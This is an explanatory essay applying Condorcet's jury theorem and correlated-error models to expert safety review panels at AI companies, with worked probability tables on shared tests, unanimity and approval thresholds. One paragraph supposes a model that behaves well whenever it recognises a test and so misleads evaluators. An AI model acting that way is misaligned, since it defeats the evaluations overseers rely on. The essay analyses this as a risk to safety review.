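# Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Correlated Errors Among Experts at One AI Lab

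## The theorem, and what it means for votes to be independent

Condorcet's jury theorem is a result in probability theory about majority votes on yes-or-no questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a defendant committed a crime. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters err independently of one another, the majority is more reliable than any single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political thinker, published the theorem in 1785. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), whose *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* reworks its assumptions, Laplace first proved it formally in 1812, and it was then forgotten until Duncan Black rediscovered it in the twentieth century. Political theorists now use it to argue that large electorates make good decisions. The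 same arithmetic explains why machine-learning engineers combine many weak classifiers into a stronger one.

The theorem also applies to panels of experts. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic ask their own staff to judge whether a new model is dangerous before launching it. How much more weight agreement among twenty of them deserves than one person's opinion depends largely on how independent their judgments are. Colleagues at one company read the same test results, have similar training, are paid by the same employer and talk to one another all day.

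### The premises, the formula and the proof

Condorcet assumed that every judge has the same competence, which is the probability *p* of giving the correct answer, and that *p* is greater than one half. He also assumed that the judges are independent, meaning that knowing whether one is right doesn't help you predict whether another is. In the modern statement, from Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021), it follows that the probability of a correct majority rises as the group grows through odd sizes (which rule out ties), and tends to one as the number of judges tends to infinity.

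A majority of *n* judges is correct when at least (*n* + 1)/2 of them are. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to pick which *k* judges get the answer right, and because the judges are independent, each of those patterns has probability p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). The probability of a correct majority is therefore

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where k runs from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Take three judges with a competence of 0.7. All three are right with probability 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.49 × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. The same formula gives the other entries here, in per cent:

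| Judges | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 21.6 | 50.0 | 64.8 | 78.4 |
| 5 | 16.3 | 50.0 | 68.3 | 83.7 |
| 9 | 9.9 | 50.0 | 73.3 | 90.1 |
| 21 | 2.6 | 50.0 | 82.6 | 97.4 |

When judges are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less reliable. If each is right 30 per cent of the time, a very large panel is almost certain to be wrong. When competence is just above one half, accuracy rises slowly as the panel grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann calculate that 100,000 voters with a competence of 0.51 reach a correct majority with probability 0.99999999987, but for nine such voters the probability is only about 0.525. A small committee therefore needs members who are good individually.

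The reason reliability rises is easiest to see by adding judges two at a time, as Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, do in their short proof. Two newcomers can change the verdict only when a single vote separates the two sides. If the correct side is one vote behind, both newcomers must be right to rescue it. If it is one vote ahead, both must be wrong to sink it. Write *n* = 2*m* + 1 for the size of the old panel. The chance of a rescue minus the chance of a sinking comes to

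P(n + 2) − P(n) = C(n, m) × p^(m + 1) × (1 − p)^(m + 1) × (2p − 1).

Every factor is positive except possibly the last, which is positive exactly when *p* exceeds one half. With *p* = 0.7, going from one judge to three adds 0.21 × 0.4 = 0.084, which is the rise from 70 to 78.4 per cent in the table.

The limit comes from the law of large numbers, which says that the share of heads in a long run of coin tosses approaches the coin's probability of heads. Independent judges of equal competence behave like tosses of one coin biased towards the truth. In a large enough group, the share of correct votes is close to *p*, and since *p* is above one half, so is that share. Shteingart and colleagues also show that the majority fails with probability at most 4p(1 − p)/(n(2p − 1)²). For *p* = 0.7 this bound is 5.25/*n*, which shrinks to zero as *n* grows. It is a crude guide to actual panels, since with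 21 judges it allows an error of 25 per cent, when the true figure is 2.6 per cent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that without equal competence, larger groups can do worse than smaller ones, because new members may be much less competent than the old ones. For example, a judge with a competence of 0.9 is right 90 per cent of the time, but the majority of a panel of that judge and two colleagues at 0.6 is right only 79.2 per cent of the time. The theorem's limiting result, that the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows, still holds with unequal competence if everyone's competence stays above one half by some fixed margin.

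### Why separate votes can still be dependent

The theorem requires jurors' errors to be independent. Their answers can still be correlated, since two competent jurors will often agree simply because both respond to the truth. *Independent Opinions* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) illustrates this with a trial: one juror's belief in guilt is a sign that the defendant is guilty, which makes a second juror's belief in guilt more likely. This kind of agreement is harmless, but there is a problem when one juror's mistake makes another juror's mistake more likely.

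Judges' errors can be correlated even if the judges never speak and nobody sees anyone else's ballot. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a group of economic advisers whether a recession is imminent at the end of 2007, as the US housing market starts to fall. The government bars the advisers from all communication and adopts the majority view. But the advisers read the same public data, and if those data make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will get the answer wrong. They may also interpret the data with the same faulty theory, for example one that assumes low correlations between the prices of certain credit default swaps. Even weather that gives everybody a headache would correlate their errors.

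Influences like these are common causes, which act on several judges at once and make their errors coincide even without any contact between them. The resulting correlation is usually positive, because one judge's error makes it more likely that the shared data are misleading, and therefore that the next judge is wrong too.

Experts at an AI company can also make errors that have a common cause, such as a flawed test. Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of changes to its safety policy that some of its tests in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low, and it may well have been. But a test with such a flaw makes a model look weaker to everyone who reads the score, even if they form their opinions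 separately and record them in secret.

For example, suppose a safety test is sound in 80 per cent of cases and misleading in 20 per cent. Reviewers read the result without conferring, and each reaches the correct conclusion with probability 0.9 if the test is sound and 0.1 if it is misleading. Each reviewer's competence is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, well above one half, so each is wrong 26 per cent of the time. But if one reviewer was wrong, the probability that a second was also wrong rises from 26 to 65 per cent, because the first error makes it much more likely that the test was misleading.

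### Holding the common causes fixed

A standard remedy in statistics is to identify the common causes and hold them fixed. Reviewers who do not influence one another are then independent again. In the example, if you already know that the test was misleading, learning that one reviewer made an error does not help you predict whether the next one did. This property is usually called conditional independence, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated the general principle in 1956.

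Dietrich and Spiekermann build a second theorem, the conditional jury theorem, on this idea. They gather the relevant facts of a case into one variable, which may include the correct answer, the shared evidence, the state of the room, or anything else that affects several judges. The theorem assumes that, given any value of this variable, the judges are independent and each judge's competence exceeds one half. Under these premises, larger groups are more reliable and reliability tends to one as the group grows, as Condorcet concluded. The most common version in the literature holds only the correct answer fixed. That accounts for the harmless agreement between jurors who both track the truth, but not for the dependence caused by misleading data or headaches.

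Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, shows that an argument for the theorem can easily slide between two ways of describing the judges' task. Across all criminal cases, a judge is plausibly right more often than wrong, which supports competence. But the judges' errors are correlated across those cases, because some cases have misleading evidence and others do not. If we instead consider one case, with its particular witnesses and fingerprints, independence becomes plausible but competence may fail. For example, an innocent defendant may have cried "I am guilty" to protect the real murderer, which would make the judges more likely to be wrong than right.

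So the facts variable has to contain a lot for independence to hold, but very little for competence to hold. The two premises are in tension but don't contradict each other, since the conditional theorem would apply in full in a world where the evidence never misled anybody. It is hard to think of an expert committee that works in such a world. The safety reviewers above don't, because their competence is 0.1 when a test is misleading.

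### Letting competence vary with the facts

The third theorem, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call the competence-sensitive jury theorem, allows for problems on which judges do badly. It keeps conditional independence but replaces competence on every problem with a weaker requirement, a tendency to competence. This means that competence is 0.6 at least as often as it is 0.4, 0.7 at least as often as 0.3, and so on for every pair of values equally far above and below one half. All judges must still be equally competent on a given problem.

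Under these premises, larger groups remain at least as reliable as smaller ones. The limit changes. Sort the problems into those where the facts favour the truth, those where they mislead, and neutral ones on which a judge does no better than a coin. By the law of large numbers, a huge group is almost certainly right on every problem where the facts favour the truth and almost certainly wrong where they mislead. On neutral problems it is right half the time. Its reliability therefore tends to

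P(the facts favour the truth) + ½ × P(the facts are neutral).

If shared evidence points the right way in 70 per cent of cases, misleads in 20 per cent and is neutral in 10 per cent, adding judges cannot raise reliability above 75 per cent. The limit for the safety reviewers is 80 per cent, the share of cases in which their test is sound.

The conclusion that larger is better depends on the exact shape of the premise, and it is more fragile than the ceiling. Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example in which half of all problems are easy, with a competence of 0.99, and half are difficult, with a competence of 0.49. Average competence is again 0.74. But the judges are sometimes at 0.49 and never at 0.51, so the tendency to competence fails, and a large group ends up right only half the time. Setting the two cases beside a panel with fully independent errors shows how little average competence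 reveals by itself. All three panels have members who are right 74 per cent of the time, and the entries are again the reliability of the majority in per cent:

| Judges | Independent errors | Competence 0.9 in 80% of cases, 0.1 in 20% | Competence 0.99 in half of cases, 0.49 in half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| 3 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 74.2 |
| 5 | 88.6 | 79.5 | 74.1 |
| 101 | over 99.9 | 80.0 | 71.0 |
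| Limit | 100 | 80 | 50 |

The decline in the last column is slow, and a lab with a few dozen reviewers would hardly notice it. The middle column matters more for panels of realistic size. Going from one judge to three achieves a little over 70 per cent of the possible gain from adding judges, and going beyond five can add only another half a percentage point.

In *Independent Opinions*, Dietrich and Spiekermann defend the assumption that problems are more often easy than misleading. They argue that a judge who discovered that she was wrong more often than right could reverse all her answers and so become right more often than wrong. This defence works only for people who find out how their past judgements turned out. A weather forecaster finds out every day, but someone who judges whether an AI model could help a novice build a weapon may never do so.

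A panel can in theory escape the ceiling if each judge gathers new evidence instead of reading a common file, like doctors who each run their own test for a virus on the same patient. Each added doctor then contributes new information, not just another interpretation of the same file. The encyclopedia entry allows that such a panel could conceivably approach infallibility as it grows, but notes that something in the patient's physiology may spoil every test. Safety tests could share a similar flaw, since they all examine the same model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could mislead five teams even if each ran its own test.

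Discussion among the judges spreads evidence and arguments, and so creates new common causes of their votes. This threatens the independence that Condorcet's original theorem assumes. In the competence-sensitive version, one can count the discussion among the facts and ask how it affects competence. If the one economist who has looked inside the banks' accounts tells the others, a misleading problem may become an easy one and the ceiling rises, but if a confident colleague spreads a bad argument, the ceiling falls. Dietrich and Spiekermann are generally optimistic about deliberation, but their theorem doesn't show which of these happens more often.

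### What would make a launch decision correct

The theorem assumes that there is a correct answer and that this answer does not depend on how the group votes. Dietrich describes two situations where this assumption is natural. In one, the group is judging a factual claim, such as whether carbon dioxide emissions cause climate change. In the other, its members share a goal and disagree only about how to reach it, like friends who all want the cheaper of two day trips but disagree about which one is cheaper.

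Parts of a launch decision are well described as questions of fact. AI companies' safety policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards or further analysis. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles its pace for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automation. Whether a model has crossed this threshold is a question of fact, though nobody can observe the answer directly. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the corresponding threshold in an earlier version of the policy, but that confidently ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

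The wording of the question can matter as much as the evidence. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, Astra. By 1 September, it had gathered more evidence and reported in *Path to Astra* that it believed the model did meet the threshold, meaning that with the right tools and access Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Whether critical capabilities can be ruled out and whether a model has them are different questions. A reviewer who thinks a model has a 20 per cent chance of meeting the threshold should agree that nobody can rule it out, but deny that the model probably meets it. If half a panel answers one question and half answers the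 other, their votes cannot be meaningfully combined.

Threshold questions are also lopsided, so a high average competence can hide a serious weakness. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 95 per cent of new models fall short of a threshold, and a reviewer judges these correctly 95 per cent of the time. The other 5 per cent cross it, but the signs are subtle, and a reviewer recognises these models only 40 per cent of the time. Average competence is about 92 per cent. If nothing else correlates the reviewers' errors, a very large panel is right about 95 per cent of the time, but it misses virtually every model that crosses the threshold, and those are the models it exists to catch.

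Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a question about values. Under Anthropic's policy, the company's risk reports are to explain whether it believes that the benefits to the world justify the risks of training and deploying its models. Two colleagues can accept the same estimate of a danger and still disagree about whether it is justified. The theorem can still apply if they share a standard, because the question is then which decision meets that standard, as with the cheaper day trip. It can also apply if there are moral facts that hold whatever the group decides, which some philosophers accept and others deny. If there is neither a shared standard nor such facts, agreement among staff shows only that they have similar values, which is unsurprising in people who chose to work at the same company. A unanimous "yes, launch it" combines judgements about facts and values, and the theorem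 is most useful for the factual part.

### Who advises and who decides

In practice, experts seldom decide a launch by voting. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a group of leaders from across the company, the Safety Advisory Group, makes expert recommendations about safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI's April 2025 update to the framework explained that the advice can range from approving a deployment to asking for further evaluation or stronger protections. The board committee can also delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments. These details may change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing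 another version of the framework.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic sometimes bases a decision to proceed partly on marginal risk, roughly the danger a model adds to what is already in the world. Both the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, must approve those decisions. Since April 2026 the trust can also request an outside review of a risk report.

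When an executive relies on the advisory group's summary, and the board committee relies on the executive's, the earlier approvals influence the later ones. The more the executive and the committee rely on these summaries, the less independent their approvals are. Three signatures may then contain little more information than one, even if they look like independent checks.

Since nobody counts ballots, the theorem is most useful as a model of how much weight to give agreement. Dietrich and Spiekermann allow for this use when they suggest reading their results as claims about private opinions, whether or not anyone votes. Suppose that five of the reviewers who are right 74 per cent of the time have looked at a model and all agree. If their errors are independent, the probability that they are right is about 99.5 per cent. If they have all read the same test, and it is misleading in a fifth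 of cases, the probability is 80 per cent, compared with 79 per cent if only two reviewers had read it and agreed.

A decision-maker also cannot tell from the agreement alone which situation she is in. Dietrich points out that an observer can often see that the evidence strongly suggests one answer, and can infer that most judges will give it. Their competence is then close to either one or zero, but she cannot tell which without already knowing the answer. She can sometimes investigate the common cause, though. In the example, adding a sixth reader of the same test result would barely change the 80 per cent figure, while proof that the test was sound would raise it above 99.9 per cent.

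## A nine-person review panel, worked through with numbers

Suppose an AI company asks nine of its employees to review whether a new model is below a dangerous capability threshold. Those who think so vote to approve the model. All nine read the same test results and vote without conferring. In 90 per cent of cases the tests are sound, and each reviewer is right with probability 0.75. In the other 10 per cent the tests are misleading, and each reviewer is right with probability 0.2. Within each kind of case, the reviewers' errors are independent. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any company.

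### From a shared test to a correlation

A reviewer's average competence is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.695. Two given reviewers are both right with probability 0.9 × 0.75² + 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.510. If their errors were independent, this would be 0.695² = 0.483. The difference of 0.027 is the covariance of their results, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Dividing it by the variance of one reviewer's result, 0.695 × 0.305 = 0.212, gives the error correlation. For any two judges with the same competence *p*, it is

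r = (P(both right) − p²) / (p(1 − p)),

which comes to 0.128 here, or about 0.13. That is a fairly weak correlation. Learning that one reviewer was wrong raises the probability that the next was wrong too from 30.5 to 39.4 per cent.

To find how often the majority is right, apply Condorcet's formula separately to each kind of case. When the tests are sound, at least five of the nine are right with probability 95.1 per cent. When the tests mislead, this falls to 2.0 per cent. The panel is therefore right 0.9 × 95.1 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 85.8 per cent of the time, compared with 89.5 per cent for nine independent reviewers of the same average competence. Other panel sizes work the same way (accuracy of the majority, in per cent):

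| Reviewers | Shared tests | Independent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 69.5 | 69.5 |
| 3 | 77.0 | 77.8 |
| 5 | 81.3 | 83.0 |
| 9 | 85.8 | 89.5 |
| 21 | 89.4 | 97.0 |
| Limit | 90 | 100 |

With nine reviewers, the correlation lowers the panel's accuracy by less than four percentage points, and the panel is still much more accurate than one person. The loss grows with the size of the panel because the panel's accuracy can't exceed 90 per cent, the share of cases in which the tests are sound. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, found a similar ceiling for juries. If all jurors rely on the same few fallible sources, even a huge jury is no more reliable than those sources.

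### Reading the result of a vote

The 85.8 per cent describes the panel before anyone has voted. Afterwards, a decision-maker also knows how the votes split, and can use Bayes' rule to update on it. Suppose that both answers were equally likely beforehand, and that the reviewers are equally competent whichever answer is correct. If the vote is 7 to 2, either seven reviewers are right or only two are. Seven are right with probability 27.0 per cent, and exactly two are right with probability 3.1 per cent. The larger side is therefore right with probability 27.0/(27.0 + 3.1), or 89.6 per cent before rounding. Here are all the possible splits, in per cent:

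| Vote | How often it occurs | Larger side right, shared tests | Larger side right, independent errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 to 4 | 14.8 | 71.9 | 69.5 |
| 6 to 3 | 23.6 | 89.2 | 92.2 |
| 7 to 2 | 30.2 | 89.6 | 98.4 |
| 8 to 1 | 23.3 | 87.0 | 99.7 |
| 9 to 0 | 8.1 | 83.4 | 99.9 |

The last column depends only on the margin. Each additional vote in the margin multiplies the odds that the larger side is right by p/(1 − p), about 2.3 here. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the example of fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. Their majority is right with probability 93.8 per cent before the votes are known, but only 84.5 per cent after an 8 to 6 split. It is therefore reasonable to trust a narrow majority less, even when nothing is wrong with the panel.

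With shared tests, confidence in the majority's verdict peaks at a 7 to 2 vote and then falls, so a unanimous panel is more likely to be wrong than one with two dissenters. A decision-maker who assumed the reviewers' errors were independent would put the chance of error after a unanimous vote at less than one in a thousand, when it is about one in six.

### Why unanimity can be the weaker evidence

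Nine reviewers can all be right because the tests were sound, or all be wrong because the tests misled. (The other ways to reach unanimity are so improbable that they hardly matter.) The odds that they are right are therefore about

0.9 × 0.75^9 to 0.1 × 0.8^9,

or roughly 5 to 1. Sound tests start with an advantage of 9 to 1. But they persuade each reviewer with probability 0.75, while misleading tests fool each reviewer with probability 0.8, so each additional member of a unanimous panel multiplies the odds by 0.75/0.8 and makes them slightly worse. A unanimous panel of 35 would be more likely wrong than right, although a panel of that size would be unanimous less than once in 10,000 cases.

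So the result depends on reviewers agreeing more closely when the evidence is misleading than when it is sound. If each reviewer had a 0.3 probability of being right when the tests mislead, instead of 0.2, a 9 to 0 vote would be right 94.4 per cent of the time and a 7 to 2 vote 90.7 per cent. Unanimity would then be the strongest evidence again, though still much weaker than if the reviewers erred independently.

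The effect also depends on how the common cause varies. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) model a common cause that varies continuously along a bell curve instead of switching between "sound" and "misleading". They prove that if errors are equally correlated for good and bad proposals, each additional approval strengthens the case that the proposal is good. If errors are more correlated for bad proposals, this can fail. In one of their examples, nine members each approve good proposals 75 per cent of the time and bad ones 25 per cent of the time, and nine approvals are weaker evidence of quality than eight.

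The nine reviewers' errors are equally correlated whichever answer is correct, yet unanimity still becomes weaker evidence because the example has no easy cases. Even with sound tests, a reviewer is right at most three quarters of the time, so agreement among all nine is a reason to suspect the tests. The bell curve includes some cases so clear that almost everybody gets them right, and these account for much of the unanimity. Real companies have such cases too, for example a small model that is far below the capability threshold. The warning about unanimity therefore seems most relevant to close calls, when competent people all agree even though one would expect them to disagree.

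### How many independent votes nine are worth

A common way to summarise correlation is to ask how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel. The usual answer compares how much the share of correct votes fluctuates from case to case. With *n* judges, the variance of the number of correct votes is the sum of *n* individual variances, each p(1 − p), and n(n − 1) covariances, each r × p(1 − p). Dividing by n² turns the number into a share:

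Var(share) = (p(1 − p)/n) × (1 + (n − 1) × r).

For *m* independent judges, the variance is p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

For the nine reviewers, the effective number is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.128), or about 4.4 votes. Twenty-one reviewers would count as 5.9 votes, and a hundred as 7.3. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, which is 7.8 here. It levels off because the variance is 0.027 + 0.185/n, and only the second term shrinks as reviewers are added and their individual mistakes average out. The first term comes from the tests, which are still sometimes sound and sometimes misleading however large the panel is.

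The effective number matches only the variance, and it can be a poor guide to other things. The nine reviewers reach the right answer 85.8 per cent of the time, which puts them between an independent panel of five (83.0) and one of seven (86.7), so by accuracy they are worth more than 4.4 votes. When all nine agree, they are worth much less than that. Someone who treated a 9 to 0 vote as four independent votes on the same side would conclude that it was right with probability 96.4 per cent, when the correct figure is 83.4.

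Sasahara and colleagues define effective panel size differently, by how often at least two votes fall on each side. In one of their simulations, fourteen correlated advisers split this way as often as 6.6 independent ones would. The variance formula puts the same panel at about 2.7 votes. Both numbers are correct under their own definitions, so a claim that a panel is "worth" so many votes means little without the definition.

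### The Gaussian model and its error floor

The bell-curve model is useful because it yields a simple formula for what happens in a very large panel. Statisticians call it a one-factor Gaussian model. Imagine that every case has some amount of bad luck *W* that affects all judges, such as confusing evidence, and that each judge *i* also has some private bad luck εᵢ. All of these are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. The judge's total is

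Zᵢ = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × εᵢ,

and the judge is right if Zᵢ falls below a cutoff. Setting the cutoff at Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function, makes each judge right with probability *p*. The number ρ is the correlation between any two judges' totals, or the latent correlation. At zero, all the luck is private. At one, it is all shared, and the judges succeed or fail together.

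In a very large panel the private luck averages out. The majority is right exactly when the shared part, √ρ × W, is below the cutoff, because more than half of the judges then succeed. The majority's error rate therefore doesn't go to zero but to

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ).

With a competence of 0.8 and a latent correlation of 0.6, the cutoff is 0.842, and dividing it by √0.6 = 0.775 gives 1.087. A standard normal draw falls below −1.087 with probability 13.9 per cent, which is the error rate for a panel of unlimited size. A single judge is wrong 20 per cent of the time, so adding infinitely many judges removes less than a third of the error. At the same competence, the error rate for an unlimited panel is 3.0 per cent for a latent correlation of 0.2, 9.2 per cent for 0.4 and 17.3 per cent for 0.8.

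A better voting rule can reduce the error but not eliminate it. Li and Hai prove that if errors are positively correlated for both good and bad proposals, any rule that uses only the votes leaves some error, however many judges there are. They also show that as the latent correlation approaches one, a panel of fixed size behaves like a single judge, whether it decides by majority, unanimity or any threshold in between.

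The latent correlation is higher than the error correlation defined earlier, which one can compute directly from a record of right and wrong answers. The error correlation is lower because a judge's answer shows only whether the total fell above or below the cutoff, which loses information. For a competence of 0.8, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.37. The effective number of votes depends on the error correlation, which caps the panel at 2.7 votes. Using 0.6 by mistake would give a cap of 1.7. The two correlations are easy to confuse in practice because researchers who study language models report both.

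Two panels with the same average competence and error correlation can have different error floors. A Gaussian panel with the nine reviewers' average competence of 0.695 and error correlation of 0.128 has a latent correlation of about 0.21. The formula gives it an error floor of 13.6 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the reviewers with the shared tests. The floors differ because the correlation between pairs of judges doesn't determine how often large groups of them fail together.

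### When a majority still beats its average member

So far, correlation has made the majority less reliable, but not worse than a single judge. With low competence and high correlation, it can be. For three equally competent judges, there is a simple test. Compare the majority with a member picked at random. They differ only when the vote is 2 to 1, and working through the cases gives

majority accuracy − competence = (P(exactly two right) − P(exactly one right)) / 3.

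The majority is therefore better than its average member only if 2 to 1 votes are right more often than they are wrong.

Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, use a model in which Condorcet's claim that larger juries are better can fail even when every juror is right more than half the time. All jurors have the same competence, each pair has the same error correlation, and there is no further dependence among groups of three or more. With three jurors, a competence of 0.55 and a correlation of 0.4, a correct 2 to 1 vote has probability 21.5 per cent and an incorrect one 23.0 per cent. The majority is right 54.5 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 55 per cent for a single juror. With five jurors, the figure falls to 52.0 per cent.

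That example is extreme for the model, which allows only limited correlation. At a competence of 0.55, the correlation can be at most about 0.43 among five jurors and at most 0.22 among nine. The assumption about larger groups also matters in less extreme cases. With the nine reviewers' competence of 0.695 and correlation of 0.128, Kaniovski and Zaigraev's formula gives an accuracy of 76.8 per cent, nine percentage points below that of the panel with shared tests.

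Positive correlation can even make a majority more accurate. Sasahara and colleagues describe three advisers who are all right half the time, all wrong a fifth of the time, and split two right to one wrong the rest of the time. Each has a competence of 0.7, and the correlation between any two is about 0.52. Their majority is right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 78.4 per cent for independent advisers, because there are no cases in which only one adviser is right. The example is contrived, and it is hard to see why a real panel would err this way.

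A theorem that Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 gives a guarantee that needs only the pairwise correlations. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state it as follows. Let *d* = n(p − ½), where *p* is average competence, so that *d* is how far the expected number of correct votes exceeds half. Let σ² be the variance of that number. Then the majority is right with probability at least

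d² / (σ² + d²).

If this is at least *p*, the majority is at least as good as its average member. For equally competent judges who share one error correlation *r*, this amounts to

r ≤ (n × ((p − ½)/p)² − 1) / (n − 1).

Nine judges with a competence of 0.8 satisfy this if their correlation is at most 0.03. For a very large panel of such judges, the limit is 0.14.

This condition is demanding, and many panels that fail it are still more accurate than their members. The nine reviewers would need a slightly negative correlation to satisfy it. The theorem guarantees them an accuracy of only 44 per cent, but they achieve 85.8 per cent. The guarantee is weak because it must hold for every pattern of errors with the given pairwise correlations, including Kaniovski and Zaigraev's.

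### Large groups, and errors that offset each other

Ladha's bound also implies that the majority's accuracy approaches one as the group grows, if average competence stays above one half by a fixed margin and the average covariance between judges shrinks to zero. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) extends this result to questions with more than two answers and to many other voting rules. Large groups can therefore be reliable even if some members are strongly correlated, provided that most pairs are not.

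For example, suppose each reviewer's errors have a correlation of 0.128 with those of four close colleagues, and none with anyone else's. A hundred such reviewers are equivalent to 66 independent voters, and doubling the number of reviewers doubles that figure. If the same correlation holds between every pair, as it does when everyone reads the same tests, a hundred reviewers are equivalent to only 7.3 independent voters. Pivato shows that the condition can hold in a social network with few enough connections. It can also hold after a simple form of discussion, in which people repeatedly average their opinions with those of others, if nobody has too much influence. A company where everyone reads the same report or follows the same respected colleague fits neither case well.

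Negative correlation is better than independence. When one judge is wrong, another is more likely to be right, for instance because each knows about the other's blind spots. Arrhenius and Markström give an extreme example in which exactly the smallest possible majority is right every time, with every such group equally likely. On a panel of nine, exactly five judges are right each time, so each judge has a competence of only 0.56, but the majority is never wrong. A majority of nine independent judges of that competence would be right about 63 per cent of the time.

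If every pair among n judges has the same correlation, that correlation cannot be lower than −1/(n − 1), because the variance of the vote cannot be negative. The limit is −0.125 for nine judges and −0.05 for twenty-one. The members of a large group cannot all have blind spots opposite to one another's, as two people can. A company could more realistically aim to reduce the positive correlations among its judges. Arrhenius and Markström ask whether choosing jurors with different moral outlooks might help, and leave the question open.

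### How many approvals to require

Majority rule treats wrongly approving a dangerous model and wrongly rejecting a safe one as equally bad. A company that considers false approvals worse can set a higher approval threshold. For the nine reviewers, the error rates, in per cent, are:

| Approvals required | Dangerous models approved, shared tests | Dangerous models approved, independent errors | Safe models rejected, shared tests |
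| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 14.2 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| 6 | 10.0 | 2.7 | 24.9 |
| 7 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 45.9 |
| 8 | 4.4 | 0.05 | 73.0 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 0.002 | 93.2 |

Requiring unanimity is meant to prevent false approvals, since a dangerous model passes only if all nine reviewers approve it. If their errors were independent, this would happen with probability 0.305^9, or about once in 44,000 cases. With shared tests it happens about once in 75 cases, nearly 600 times as often, and almost always because the test results were misleading. This is still much better than a single reviewer, who approves 30.5 per cent of dangerous models, but requiring unanimity also means the panel rejects 93 per cent of safe ones.

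Li and Hai prove for their model in general that a unanimity rule passes more bad proposals as members' errors on those proposals become more correlated. At the other extreme, a rule that requires only one approval is meant to rescue good proposals that most members misjudge, but it rescues fewer of them as the errors become more correlated.

Raising the threshold can even make a large panel's decisions worse. Suppose 75 per cent of reviewers approve a safe model when the tests are sound, and 80 per cent approve a dangerous one when the tests mislead. A very large panel that required 78 per cent approval would then reject every safe model and approve only dangerous ones.

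To choose a threshold, one has to weigh the two errors. Following earlier work by the economists Sah and Stiglitz, Li and Hai combine costs and prior probabilities into one number:

κ = (P(bad) × cost of a false approval) / (P(good) × cost of a false rejection).

A given number of approvals justifies accepting the model if that number is more than κ times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. For independent reviewers, this likelihood ratio is 2.3 for five approvals, 11.8 for six, 61 for seven and over 1,600 for nine. With shared tests, it rises from 2.6 for five approvals to 8.3 for six and 8.6 for seven, then falls to 6.7 for eight and 5.0 for nine.

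If κ is 1, a simple majority is best in both cases. Li and Hai prove that the best threshold never falls as κ rises, whatever the pattern of correlation. But shared tests limit how much a strict threshold can achieve. Suppose that safe and dangerous models are equally common and a false approval is ten times as bad as a false rejection, so that κ is 10. An independent panel should then require six approvals. For the panel with shared tests, no number of approvals is enough, and the company would do better to reject every model than to follow the vote. If only one model in ten is dangerous, κ falls to about 1.1 and a simple majority is best again. If a false approval is then a hundred times as bad, κ rises to about 11 and the company should again reject every model.

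At values between 5.0 and 6.7, the best rule is to approve with six, seven or eight votes but not with nine. This would be an odd company policy. If the vote on a close question is unanimous, it would be more sensible to check the tests.

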